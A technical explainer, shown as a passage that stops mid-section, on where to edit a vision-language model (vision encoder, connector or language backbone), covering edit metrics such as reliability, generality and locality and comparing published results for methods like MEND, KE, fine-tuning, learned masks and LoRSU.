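# Where to edit a vision-language model: vision encoder, connector or language backbone

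## The parts of a vision-language model and how an edit is judged

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Like text-only language models, they store many facts in their weights (the numbers set during training), and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to correct one answer while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone. A vision-language model usually consists of three networks joined end to end, so the correction could go into any of them, whereas a text-only model has just one.

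### From the image to the answer

Take a photo of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, and the question "Which city is this building in?" Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use almost the same example, and they write the path from input to answer as a nested function:

answer = g(p(f(image)), embedded question)

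Here f is the vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing that part of the image in its context. Many models take their encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The connector p converts the features into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the question's word embeddings. The language backbone g is a large language model that reads the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes the answer. In this formula, f and p don't receive the question, so the model first combines image and question information in g.

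The simplest connector is a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used one for LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They computed the visual tokens as H = W·Z, where Z is the image features and W is a trained projection matrix. They first trained W alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained W and the language backbone together, and kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. For the successor model, LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP (two matrices with a nonlinear function between them) and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels then form a 24 by 24 grid, which gives 576 visual tokens, one per patch.

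The other common connector is the Q-Former, which *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced to join a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model. It is a small transformer with 188 million parameters. It takes 32 learned query vectors, each 768 numbers long. In every other block, these queries gather information from the image features through cross-attention, in which each query takes a weighted mixture of the features. A CLIP encoder of the size LLaVA uses produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768, under a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then converts the 32 vectors to the width of the word embeddings, and they go in front of the text. "Editing the connector" can therefore mean changing one matrix or a whole transformer, depending on the model. A single visual token from a Q-Former also doesn't correspond to a fixed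 patch of the image.

Some models don't follow this three-part path. Cross-attention models such as *Flamingo* (2022) insert extra layers between the blocks of the language model. These layers read the image features directly, so no visual tokens are placed in the input sequence. Natively multimodal models, as *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, train end to end on images and text from the beginning instead of attaching vision to a finished language model. A few recent models feed image patches straight into the backbone, so they have no vision encoder to edit. But most models still use a pretrained vision encoder, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

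### The recognition step and the recall step

Suppose the model answers "Toronto" when given the photo. It may have mistaken the Space Needle for the CN Tower, which is in Toronto. In that case, the recognition step failed, and the recall step then retrieved the stored fact about the wrong entity. Or the model may have identified the Space Needle correctly and retrieved the wrong city. Two further questions help to tell these cases apart: "What building is this?" with the photo, and "Which city is the Space Needle in?" without it.

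Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built the PopVQA dataset on this principle in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. The dataset holds 15,395 entity-image pairs, mostly of celebrities, with some landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked factual questions about those entities twice, once with the name in the text and once with the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 925 entities and answered 45.3% of the questions correctly with the name and 27.6% with the image. Qwen2-VL recognised 3,143 entities and answered 47.6% correctly with the name and 43.3% with the image.

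A third possibility for the Space Needle is that the model can name the tower and can give the city when the name appears in text, but fails to combine the two. This counts as a failure of the recall step, even though the weights contain the fact. The comparison is imperfect because an image sometimes reveals the answer (a player in a French national shirt probably speaks French). But such clues raise the scores with images, so they cannot explain why those scores are lower.

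A wrong answer also doesn't show that the vision encoder lost the relevant information. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of animals with altered features, such as an extra leg, and all three scored near zero on questions about the pictures. They then trained a decoder, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw an image from the information remaining at the image positions in the last layer of the language backbone. Human annotators found the altered count in 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn pictures, so the information had reached the last layer but the models had not used it. Leg counts are coarse features, however, while telling one observation tower from another may depend on fine detail, some of which encoders discard, according to earlier work.

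An editor who wants the model to answer "Seattle" could intervene at any of the three sites. A change to the vision encoder alters the features produced from the photo. A change to the connector keeps those features but alters the visual tokens made from them. A change to the language backbone alters what the model does with the tokens, or which city it has stored for the landmark. In principle, each of these can correct the answer for this photo, whichever step went wrong. But if the model mistook the tower for the CN Tower and the editor rewrites the backbone's stored city for the CN Tower, the model will answer "Seattle" for this photo and for every photo of the CN Tower. An editor has to test more than the corrected answer to catch this error.

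### Measuring an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines a model editor as a function that takes an input, the desired output, a loss function and the model's current weights, and returns new weights. In its example, a language model still names Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom. After the edit, the model should answer "Boris Johnson" to the original question (reliability) and to the rephrased question "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), while its answer about which team Messi plays for should not change (locality).

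With images, two of the three requirements each split in two, which gives five measures. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines them in its benchmark, MMEdit, and later papers have largely kept them. In the formulas below, M is the model before the edit and M′ is the model after it; i, q and a are the edited image, the question and the new answer. The expression 1[…] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise, and E is the average over all test cases.

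| Measure | Formula | For the Space Needle edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edited case gives the new answer | E 1[M′(i, q) = a] | The same photo and question give "Seattle" |
| Text generality: so does a reworded question q₂ | E 1[M′(i, q₂) = a] | "In what city does this tower stand?" gives "Seattle" |
| Image generality: so does another image i₂ of the same thing | E 1[M′(i₂, q) = a] | A photo of the tower at night gives "Seattle" |
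| Text locality: an unrelated text-only question t keeps its answer | E 1[M′(t) = M(t)] | "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" gets the same answer as before |
| Multimodal locality: an unrelated image j with its own question r keeps its answer | E 1[M′(j, r) = M(j, r)] | A photo of a dog gets the same breed as before |

Both locality measures compare the edited model's outputs with its outputs before the edit, not with the correct answers, so an old mistake that survives the edit raises the score. A text-only question never passes through f or p, so an edit confined to either of them always gets a perfect score for text locality.

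The generality formulas printed by Cheng and colleagues compare the edited model's answer on the reworded question or new image with its answer on the original one. Taken literally, they would give a failed edit a perfect score if the model kept giving the same wrong answer everywhere. The published numbers cannot come from that rule, because the unedited models score zero on text generality for visual questions. *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the target answer in the formula, and the table uses that version.

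Reliability also depends on how "=" is defined. Cheng and colleagues report two versions. Exact match requires the whole output to agree with the label, while accuracy is the share of individual tokens that agree. When they fine-tuned the last language layer of MiniGPT-4 (a model that adds a projection layer to BLIP-2's vision encoder and Q-Former), token accuracy on the edited visual questions was 70.08%, but only 0.10% of the outputs matched the label exactly. A reliability figure of 70% may therefore describe an edit that almost never produced the full correct answer. Even before any edit, the same model reached 31.25% token accuracy on image captions.

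The test data have weaknesses too. For MMEdit, Cheng and colleagues collected cases that a model had got wrong in existing question-answering and captioning datasets, had a language model reword the questions, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new pictures from captions. The generated pictures are reasonable tests for questions such as how many skyscrapers are visible, but they work badly for named entities, because a picture generated from "a tall tower under a blue sky" may not show the Space Needle. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a held-out image of the same concept. It also describes a problem with benchmarks that insert deliberately false answers. If an edit relabels pictures of a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, as "oboe", nobody can say what the right answer for a real oboe should be.

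For locality, MMEdit draws its text-only questions from Natural Questions and its image questions from OK-VQA, a set of visual questions that need outside knowledge. These questions are rarely related to the edited fact, so the CN Tower mishap described above would probably leave both scores unchanged. A high locality score on MMEdit is best read as a sign that the edit did no gross damage. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that the field has largely overlooked locality, and tests it separately with random images, no image and consistent images. These tests showed that edits to textual knowledge had the side effect of making models underuse the image.

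### The editing methods

Six methods recur in the experiments on edit sites.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the single corrected example, usually in one chosen layer or module. Mitchell and colleagues note that it tends to overfit, which harms both generality and locality.
- MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks that take the fine-tuning gradient for an edit and transform it into a more targeted weight change.
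- KE, or KnowledgeEditor, from De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, likewise trains a separate network (a hypernetwork) to predict the weight change for each edit.
- SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), leaves the base model as it is and stores edits in a cache. A classifier checks whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if it does, a second model answers in place of the first.
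- In-context editing changes no weights either. It puts the new fact into the prompt, along with worked examples retrieved for their similarity to it.
- ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treats one MLP layer of a language model as a store of keys and values, and makes a rank-one change to its weight matrix so that the key for a subject retrieves a new value. Their illustration, in a text-only model, moves the Space Needle to Paris.

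SERAC and in-context editing can score very well on reliability, but they are of little use for comparing edit sites because neither changes the vision encoder, the connector or the backbone. Cheng and colleagues compared modules using fine-tuning, KE and MEND, the methods in their set that let the experimenter choose which weights to change.

### What papers mean by a "visual" edit

The literature has no settled names for the sites, so those comparisons are easy to misread. Cheng and colleagues divide a model into a "vision module" and a "textual module". In their experiments, the "vision module" is a connector, namely the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and the projection layer in MiniGPT-4. Their results for the "vision block" therefore don't show the effect of editing the vision encoder itself.

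In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the baseline "FT(Vis)" fine-tunes the visual encoder. Its name closely resembles "FT-V", Shi and colleagues' label for a baseline from Cheng and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also use "visual" in a third sense. Their method edits "visual layer 19" and "textual layer 16", which are both layers of the language backbone. The adjectives refer to the tokens whose internal representations the method changes, visual tokens at layer 19 and text tokens at layer 16. The method leaves the vision encoder and the connector unchanged.

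In different papers, a "visual" edit can mean a change to the connector's weights, the encoder's weights or some activations deep inside the language model. The papers' scores therefore help in choosing where to edit only when it is clear which parameters or representations each experiment changed.

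## Editing the vision encoder

The vision encoder in LLaVA and similar models runs before the model reads any text, so it produces the same features for a photo whether the user asks about the city, the architect or the weather. An encoder edit therefore changes the input to all of those answers and cannot change only the answer about the city. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property to model how such systems mention objects that aren't in the picture. Their variable for the objects present depends only on the image and stays constant while the system writes its reply.

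The vision encoder doesn't see the question, and whether this helps or hurts an edit depends on the mistake. If the model takes the Space Needle for the CN Tower, the name, city and height it gives are all likely to be wrong. An encoder edit that gives the photo the features of the Space Needle would correct all three, along with answers that nobody thought to check. But if the model recognises the tower and has stored the wrong city for it, an encoder edit can produce "Seattle" only by making the photo resemble something else that the model places in Seattle. The model would then probably get the tower's name wrong.

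The perfect text-locality score of an encoder edit is no achievement of the editor. Somebody who filled the encoder with random numbers would score 100% too, and the resulting model couldn't tell a tower from a dog. The protection is real, and it matters to anyone who also uses the model for text, but it comes from the site and not from the editing method. If a paper averages the five measures into one score, any encoder edit starts with 20 points out of 100 before it has corrected anything. (The guarantee fails if a benchmark sends a blank image along with its text-only questions, because the encoder then runs.)

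A more telling test uses the same picture as the edit but a different question. MMEdit has no such test. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) includes one in M3Bench, its benchmark for medical models, because users often ask several questions about the same scan. After the editor corrects the answer about one finding in an image, the test checks whether the model still answers correctly about a second finding in the same image. An encoder edit changes the features that both answers depend on.

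### A numerical example

The following calculation is an idealisation. Real encoders are deep and nonlinear, and their feature vectors are about a thousand numbers long. Here two numbers stand for a picture. The edited picture is u = (1, 0) and a similar picture is v = (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length one, and their similarity (the dot product) is 0.8. A single matrix W turns a picture into an output, and the editor wants the output for u to move by d. Many changes to W would do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

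ΔW = d uᵀ

This moves the output for u by d, because uᵀu = 1, and the output for v by d(uᵀv) = 0.8d. Neither shift depends on the user's question, because the question doesn't appear in the calculation.

Suppose the editor makes the same kind of minimum change in the language backbone, at a point where the key combines the picture and the question with equal weight: k = (u, q)/√2. Here q is a unit vector for the question, and the vectors for unrelated questions are orthogonal. The similarity between two keys is then the average of their picture and question similarities.

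| Test case | Shift after the encoder edit | Shift after the backbone edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited picture, edited question | d | d |
| Edited picture, unrelated question | d | 0.5d |
| Similar picture, same question | 0.8d | 0.9d |
| Similar picture, unrelated question | 0.8d | 0.4d |
| Unrelated picture, same question | 0 | 0.5d |

The backbone edit halves the disturbance to other questions about the edited picture. It also has a slightly larger effect on a similar picture with the same question, which is useful if that picture shows the Space Needle at night but harmful if it shows the CN Tower. Each edit affects those two pictures equally when both have a similarity of 0.8 to the edited picture. As the last row shows, however, the backbone edit also adds a push of 0.5d when "Which city is this building in?" is asked about a building that looks nothing like the Space Needle, while the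 encoder edit does not affect that building.

Whether a push of 0.5d changes an answer depends on how close the model was to answering differently. The two shifts are also slightly different quantities. At the encoder, d is a change in the features, which the backbone still has to turn into words. A change that separates one tower from another may not affect the answer to a question about the colour of the sky. The table lists the cases that each edit exposes to side effects, but counting the answers that change requires an experiment.

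### Learning where to edit an image classifier

Most research on editing vision transformers concerns image classifiers, which consist of a vision transformer and a final linear layer that turns its features into probabilities for a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to correct one misclassified picture at a time. They focused mainly on choosing which weights to change.

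They began with a coarse search, fine-tuning three neighbouring layers at a time, from layers 1–3 up to layers 10–12, on 100 pictures of volleyball that the classifier had labelled as basketball. They tuned the attention modules, which pass information between patches, separately from the MLPs. Changing the attention modules did more damage to unrelated predictions. The MLPs in layers 8–10 gave the best balance between correcting errors and preserving other predictions, so the researchers made all later edits there.

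Within those three layers, a hypernetwork makes a finer choice for each picture. Unlike those in MEND and KE, it outputs no weight change, only a mask m, a list of ones and zeros marking the rows and columns of the weight matrices that may change. The edited weights are

w′ = w + m ⊙ Δw

where Δw is the change from gradient descent and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in the mask leaves a weight as it was.

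Training such a hypernetwork takes many examples of errors, and real ones are hard to collect. Yang and colleagues made them with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture onto another. The patches were 48 to 128 pixels a side, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch disturbs the classifier's prediction, and the edit has to restore the prediction the classifier made on the clean picture, so no human labels are needed. The patches also imitate some of the changes that cause real errors, such as an odd background or an unexpected object nearby.

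The training has two nested loops. The inner loop takes five gradient steps on the weights that the mask leaves open, which pulls the prediction for the patched picture back towards the clean one. The outer loop then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce

(loss after the five steps) + λ × (number of ones in the mask)

The second term keeps the mask sparse, because changing fewer weights should cause fewer side effects. A mask of strict ones and zeros gives no usable gradient, so training uses a steep sigmoid instead. Training the hypernetwork for the larger of two classifiers took about nine hours on one graphics card.

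To correct a real error, the editor passes the misclassified picture through the classifier and the hypernetwork, and keeps the mask entries above a threshold. It then fine-tunes only the weights they mark, using the correct label, until the loss falls below 0.01 or 100 steps have passed. A higher threshold lets fewer weights change. In the experiments, the share that could change ranged from 12.4% down to 0.83%.

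For the benchmark, Yang and colleagues downloaded photographs from Flickr and searched for those on which their classifier disagreed most with a stronger one. This gave them 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each representing a different error, such as labelling water towers as beacons. They added 860 oil paintings and 1,092 scenes under stage lighting, all made by image generators. After an edit on one picture, they measured generalisation as accuracy on the rest of its group, which is close to image generality. To test locality, they chose 2,071 pictures near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small disturbance can flip the label.

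Most methods corrected the edited picture nearly 100% of the time, but they differed in their effects on other pictures. MEND and KE disturbed many unrelated predictions when they corrected the Flickr photographs, and they generalised poorly on the generated pictures. LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices and adds them to the existing weights, kept unrelated predictions stable, but its corrections seldom carried over to the rest of the group. The learned masks gave the best trade-off between generalisation and locality on both classifiers.

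Part of that advantage comes from changing few weights. Random masks of the same density did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that favours sparse changes, and they fell far behind the learned masks only when less than 1.65% of the weights could change. But the learned masks do seem to pick out something specific to the error, since they overlapped heavily for pictures with the same confusion and much less for pictures with different confusions.

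Yang and colleagues edited a classifier, which only labels a picture, so they could not measure whether an edit damaged answers to other questions about the same picture. That damage is the main worry when choosing where to edit a vision-language model. Their method also starts from a label for the picture, but the encoder inside a vision-language model has no label layer. The training signal has to come either from the written answer, back through the backbone and the connector, or from a caption, as in CLIP's own training. Yang and colleagues left multimodal language models to future work.

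### Later work on classifiers

Later papers differ on which weights to change. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention modules influence a vision transformer's predictions more than MLP layers do. Their method finds the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. It then learns a projection matrix that limits the effect on unrelated pictures. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier editing methods. Their finding about attention needn't contradict the coarse search by Yang and colleagues, with whom they share a co-author. If attention strongly influences all predictions, fine-tuning it on one picture may well disturb many others, while removing a few features from selected heads does less harm.

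Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, returned to editing MLP layers, this time in classifiers for medical images. For each misclassified image, they added noise, restored the original activity of one MLP layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right label recovered. They edited the three layers that produced the largest recovery. They calculated the weight change directly, using a formula that limits it to having almost no effect on a set of anchor images (500 by default) that the classifier already gets right.

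In the two-number example, an editor who must move u = (1, 0) by d and leave the similar picture (0.8, 0.6) unchanged needs ΔW = d(1, −4/3). This change is larger than the simple edit, and it moves the unrelated picture (0, 1) by −1.33d, while the simple edit didn't move it. A real encoder has many more dimensions, and so more room for a harmless change, but the editor still has to decide which pictures to protect.

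On a dataset of skin conditions, Liu and colleagues' X-Edit corrected 92 of 93 errors and lowered test accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. Plain fine-tuning corrected all 93 but lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and the learned masks of Yang and colleagues corrected 77 and lowered it by 28.4 points. On one of two liver fibrosis tasks, X-Edit and plain fine-tuning both corrected all eight errors, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points with X-Edit and 56.7 with fine-tuning. The masks corrected only one. The comparison puts the masks at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues designed them for a single correction and here one classifier had to absorb up to 93. The liver test set is also small, at 141 images. Still, anyone who maintains a deployed model will need to correct more than one error, and the masks did this poorly.

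*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing (2025)* changes the classifier's rule for a whole class rather than for single pictures. This suits a model that gets a whole category wrong, but it gives no extra control over which questions the edit affects.

### Changing the encoder inside a vision-language model

Few studies directly test editing the vision encoder. A direct test would edit only the encoder of a vision-language model that misrecognises one thing, then check the corrected answer, new pictures of the same thing, and other questions about the picture used for the edit. Most multimodal editing benchmarks don't edit the encoder. The vision-side results in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, come from editing the connector. The FT(Vis) baseline mentioned above is an exception. The remaining evidence comes mostly from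 work with other aims.

Panos, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models*, adapted LLaVA-1.5 to unfamiliar kinds of image. They started from a case where LLaVA didn't recognise a person cooking at a stove in home-camera footage but correctly described the same activity in an image generated by DALL·E 2. The backbone could evidently handle cooking, so they attributed the failure to the encoder. Their method, LoRSU, trains two of the 16 attention heads in each encoder layer and a fraction of the weights in the first MLP matrix, choosing those with the largest gradients.

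They trained on 5, 20 or 50 images per class, in five successive batches of classes. For comparison, they trained LoRA matrices in the backbone alone, or in all three parts of the model. They also tried two losses for the encoder. The CLIP loss trains it to match images with captions and doesn't involve the backbone. The answer loss is computed on the model's written answer, and its gradients pass back through the backbone and the connector, which takes about 25 times as much computation as the CLIP loss. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on 50 images per class, with the average change on the other datasets in brackets.

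| Target dataset | Encoder, CLIP loss | Encoder, answer loss | Backbone only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | +9.7 (−1.3) | +6.9 (−0.4) | −0.7 (−0.3) | −3.9 (−2.1) |
| Satellite images | +7.0 (+0.2) | −0.7 (−0.5) | +1.0 (+0.2) | −9.5 (−0.6) |
| Activities in home footage | +19.1 (−0.4) | +22.0 (−1.1) | +9.9 (0.0) | +15.1 (−0.7) |
| Aircraft types | +8.2 (−0.7) | +8.9 (−0.4) | +4.6 (+0.4) | +17.9 (−0.9) |
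| Spatial relations | +2.3 (−0.3) | +23.4 (−3.6) | +21.9 (+1.0) | +21.0 (+1.1) |
| Hateful memes | +0.3 (+0.2) | +12.2 (+0.2) | +10.2 (−2.1) | +12.3 (−3.7) |

On traffic signs and satellite images, training the encoder with the CLIP loss helped and training the backbone did little or nothing, as one would expect if the model's trouble was recognising unusual pictures. On spatial relations and hateful memes, training the backbone seemed to work better than training the encoder on captions, but the encoder did as well as the backbone when trained with the answer loss. Panos and colleagues suggest that this loss fits the encoder's features better to the frozen backbone. It may also help that every item in the spatial dataset asks whether a caption is true. The encoder doesn't see the question, but this matters little when all the questions are alike, and a general shift towards "true" or "false"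 could account for part of the gain. With only five images per class, which is closer to editing, the backbone still did better. It gained 16.8 points on spatial relations against the encoder's 10.5, and 7.4 on memes, where the encoder lost 0.8.

The results depend heavily on how the encoder is updated. When Panos and colleagues trained all its weights with the CLIP loss on 50 satellite images per class, accuracy on satellite images fell by 41.4 points. Training ordinary LoRA in the encoder on traffic signs lowered scores on the other datasets by an average of 11.1 points. LoRSU avoided most of this damage. These results are good evidence for editing the encoder to fix poor recognition of a whole kind of picture, but much weaker evidence for editing it to correct one answer, because even LoRSU's smallest runs used five images of every class. Panos and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues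 as finding severe forgetting after updates to vision encoders, but that experiment edited connectors, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

An encoder edit can also target one person. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) changed a single layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder so that the model would no longer name a particular celebrity. They computed the gradient only once, using a loss that pushes pictures of the person away from the matching text. They looked for a layer where this gradient was large relative to the weights and nearly orthogonal to the gradient for other data. They then moved that layer's weights along the first gradient, using a binary search to set the step size.

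Across ten celebrities, with 100 pictures each, the share of correct names fell from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. The side effects were moderate. The average score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 61.3 to 60.2, and the perception score on MME, a broader benchmark, fell from 1,481 to 1,296. As with the classifiers, removing the target was easier than preserving the model's other abilities. In separate tests on CLIP, Cai and colleagues found that changing a randomly chosen layer also removed the identity, but left ImageNet accuracy at 33.4%, compared with 60.0% for a well-chosen layer.

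Editing one layer of the encoder can therefore change whom a vision-language model can name. But removing a name is easier than correcting one, because any wrong name counts as a successful removal, while a correction must produce the right name. Cai and colleagues also used 1,000 to 6,000 image-caption pairs for each person, whereas someone correcting a single wrong answer may have only one picture.

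An editor can also leave the encoder's weights alone and alter its output. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models (2025)* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses features as a combination of many units, each ideally standing for one concept. With the autoencoder placed after LLaVA's CLIP encoder, turning up the unit for pandas makes the unchanged language backbone write about a panda that isn't in the picture. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, however, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) could steer only 10–15% of the neurons and features they examined. Suppressing selected features still made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, in which words written on an object lead to a wrong label. To use such a method as a correction, an editor would need a way to apply it only to the right pictures,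 since it would otherwise change the output for all of them.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to comparing sites for correcting individual errors. They used a 7-billion-parameter medical model and an editor that stores corrections as LoRA adapters and switches one on only when a new input resembles a stored case. They put adapters in the backbone alone, then in the backbone and the connector, and then in the encoder as well. With adapters in the late layers of the backbone, the overall score on their ten tests (a harmonic mean, with a maximum of 1) was 0.45 for the backbone alone, 0.49 with the connector and 0.48 with all three. With adapters in all backbone layers, the scores were 0.42, 0.42 and 0.43. On the test that asks about a second finding in the same image, the late-layer scores were 0.43, 0.42 and 0.41. They conclude that adding the encoder brings no consistent gain and makes the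 results less stable.

That is a fair reason not to add the encoder to a backbone edit that already works. But the comparison doesn't show how an encoder edit performs by itself, because every version also changed the backbone. The switching mechanism may also hide side effects. It compares the model's hidden state for the new question with the stored ones, so it can turn an encoder adapter off when the user asks something else about the same scan. A permanent change to the encoder's weights would apply to that question as well.

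## Editing the connector, and why vision-side edits came out less reliable

Like the vision encoder, most connectors don't take the question as input, so an edit to the connector can affect every question about a picture but no text-only question. The belief that the vision side of a model is hard to edit comes in large part from a 2023 experiment on connectors by Cheng and colleagues. Their result holds for one kind of editor but not for plain fine-tuning.

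### What a connector edit changes

A connector can only use differences that the encoder passes on. Editing the connector can magnify a slight difference between the features of two towers, but if the encoder gave both towers identical features, no connector edit could make the backbone treat them differently.

For a linear projector, the effect of an edit is easy to write down. The first LLaVA computes each visual token as h = Wz, where z is the feature vector of one patch, and it uses the same matrix W for every patch. Suppose the editor takes one step of gradient descent towards the answer "Seattle". Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the patches of the edited photo, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the visual token for patch i. The step changes the matrix by

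ΔW = −η Σᵢ gᵢ zᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate. The visual token for a patch z in any other picture then moves by

ΔW z = −η Σᵢ gᵢ (zᵢ · z)

This shift is large if z resembles patches of the edited photo that had a large gradient. If those patches include blue sky as well as the tower, the edit also shifts the tokens for blue sky in a picture of a beach. The shift doesn't depend on the user's question. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector isn't linear, but it also applies the same weights to each patch separately, so it has the same problem.

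A Q-Former uses the same 32 queries and the same weights for every image, though it doesn't process the image patch by patch. In BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, it also doesn't receive the question the model is answering.

Unlike BLIP-2, its 2023 successor InstructBLIP feeds the question to the Q-Former. The queries and the words of the question exchange information through self-attention, so the queries can gather different features from the same photo for "Which city is this building in?" and "What colour is the sky?". In the formula for the answer, p(f(image)) becomes p(f(image), question). An edit to this connector could in principle change the visual tokens for the city question without changing those for the sky question. In BLIP-2, both questions get the same 32 tokens, whether or not the connector has been edited. None of the experiments below edited a connector that takes the question as input,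 so their results may not apply to InstructBLIP.

### The 2023 comparison

Cheng and colleagues took the visual questions for MMEdit from VQAv2, a large question-answering dataset, choosing ones that BLIP-2 had answered badly. They used 6,346 edits to train the editors and 2,093 for testing. Their BLIP-2 had 3.8 billion parameters and used OPT as its language backbone, while their MiniGPT-4 had 7.3 billion and used Vicuna. Before editing, neither model gave an exactly correct answer to any of the test questions.

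They then used MEND, KE and fine-tuning to edit either the Q-Former or OPT in BLIP-2, and either the projection layer or the last few layers of Vicuna in MiniGPT-4. With MEND, reliability in BLIP-2 was 99.4% for the language module but only 65.2% for the "vision module". They concluded that the vision module is harder to edit. That module was the Q-Former, so the 65.2% doesn't measure how hard the vision encoder is to edit.

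The 99.4% matches MEND's token accuracy in the paper's main results, where its exact match is 98.51%, so the 65.2% is presumably token accuracy too. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper as reporting 92.60% reliability for MEND on the same model and dataset, so the figures may have changed between versions. Even compared with that lower figure, 65.2% would be 27 points worse.

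Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture causes the gap. An edit to the last language layer changes the output directly, while an edit to the vision module changes only the input to the language model, so it has less impact. They add that the two modalities may store factual knowledge in separate parameters, and that the language model has a great many of them.

Plain fine-tuning did no worse at the connector in the same paper's main results. This is evidence against distance from the output being the main cause, because that should make every editing method do worse there. The table gives exact match in percent, with token accuracy in brackets.

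| Model and task | Connector | Last language layer |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, visual questions | 60.56 (60.98) | 57.66 (57.97) |
| BLIP-2, captions | 18.94 (79.30) | 16.60 (61.08) |
| MiniGPT-4, visual questions | 36.3 (72.52) | 0.10 (70.08) |
| MiniGPT-4, captions | 3.10 (60.77) | 0.00 (65.41) |

The connector scores higher on exact match in all four rows and on token accuracy in three. The size of the difference depends heavily on the metric. On MiniGPT-4's visual questions, the connector leads by 36 points on exact match but by 2.4 on token accuracy.

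Connector edits had milder side effects than language-layer edits in BLIP-2 but not in MiniGPT-4. The explanation implies they should be milder in both, since connector edits supposedly have less impact on the model. After fine-tuning on visual questions, multimodal locality was 8.47% for BLIP-2's connector and 3.06% for its last language layer. In MiniGPT-4 it was 9.29% for the connector and 15.75% for the language layer. Fine-tuning the connector thus changed more than 90% of the outputs for unrelated images in both models, which shows how hard it is to limit such edits to the intended answers.

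In the language module, MEND reached a token accuracy of 99.4%, against 57.97% for fine-tuning the last layer. In the Q-Former, MEND scored 65.2% and fine-tuning scored 60.98%. Fine-tuning worked about as well in the connector as in the language layer, but MEND's lead over it was only four percentage points in the connector, compared with 41 in the language module.

### Fine-tuning in later papers

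Four later papers fine-tuned a vision-side part and a language layer of the same models, but their labels cover different parts.

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 8,174 edits based on real photographs of named entities. Each edit gives the entity in a photo a false identity, so the model might have to recognise a picture of Wichita Falls, Texas, as Fort Smith. The paper's vision-side fine-tuning method, "FT (Vis)", changes the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 and the projector in LLaVA-1.5, but in Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 it changes a late layer of the vision encoder. An average over all five models would therefore combine connector edits with vision-encoder edits.

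In *MMKE-Bench*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the clearer label "FT-Alignment" and edit the connector in all three of their models. Their benchmark represents each piece of knowledge as a short free-form text instead of a single fact, which makes the edits harder.

In *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024), Zeng, Yang and colleagues ran their "FT-Visual" baseline with VLKEB's code, which suggests that they edited the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The supplement to the 2025 conference version adds LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5.

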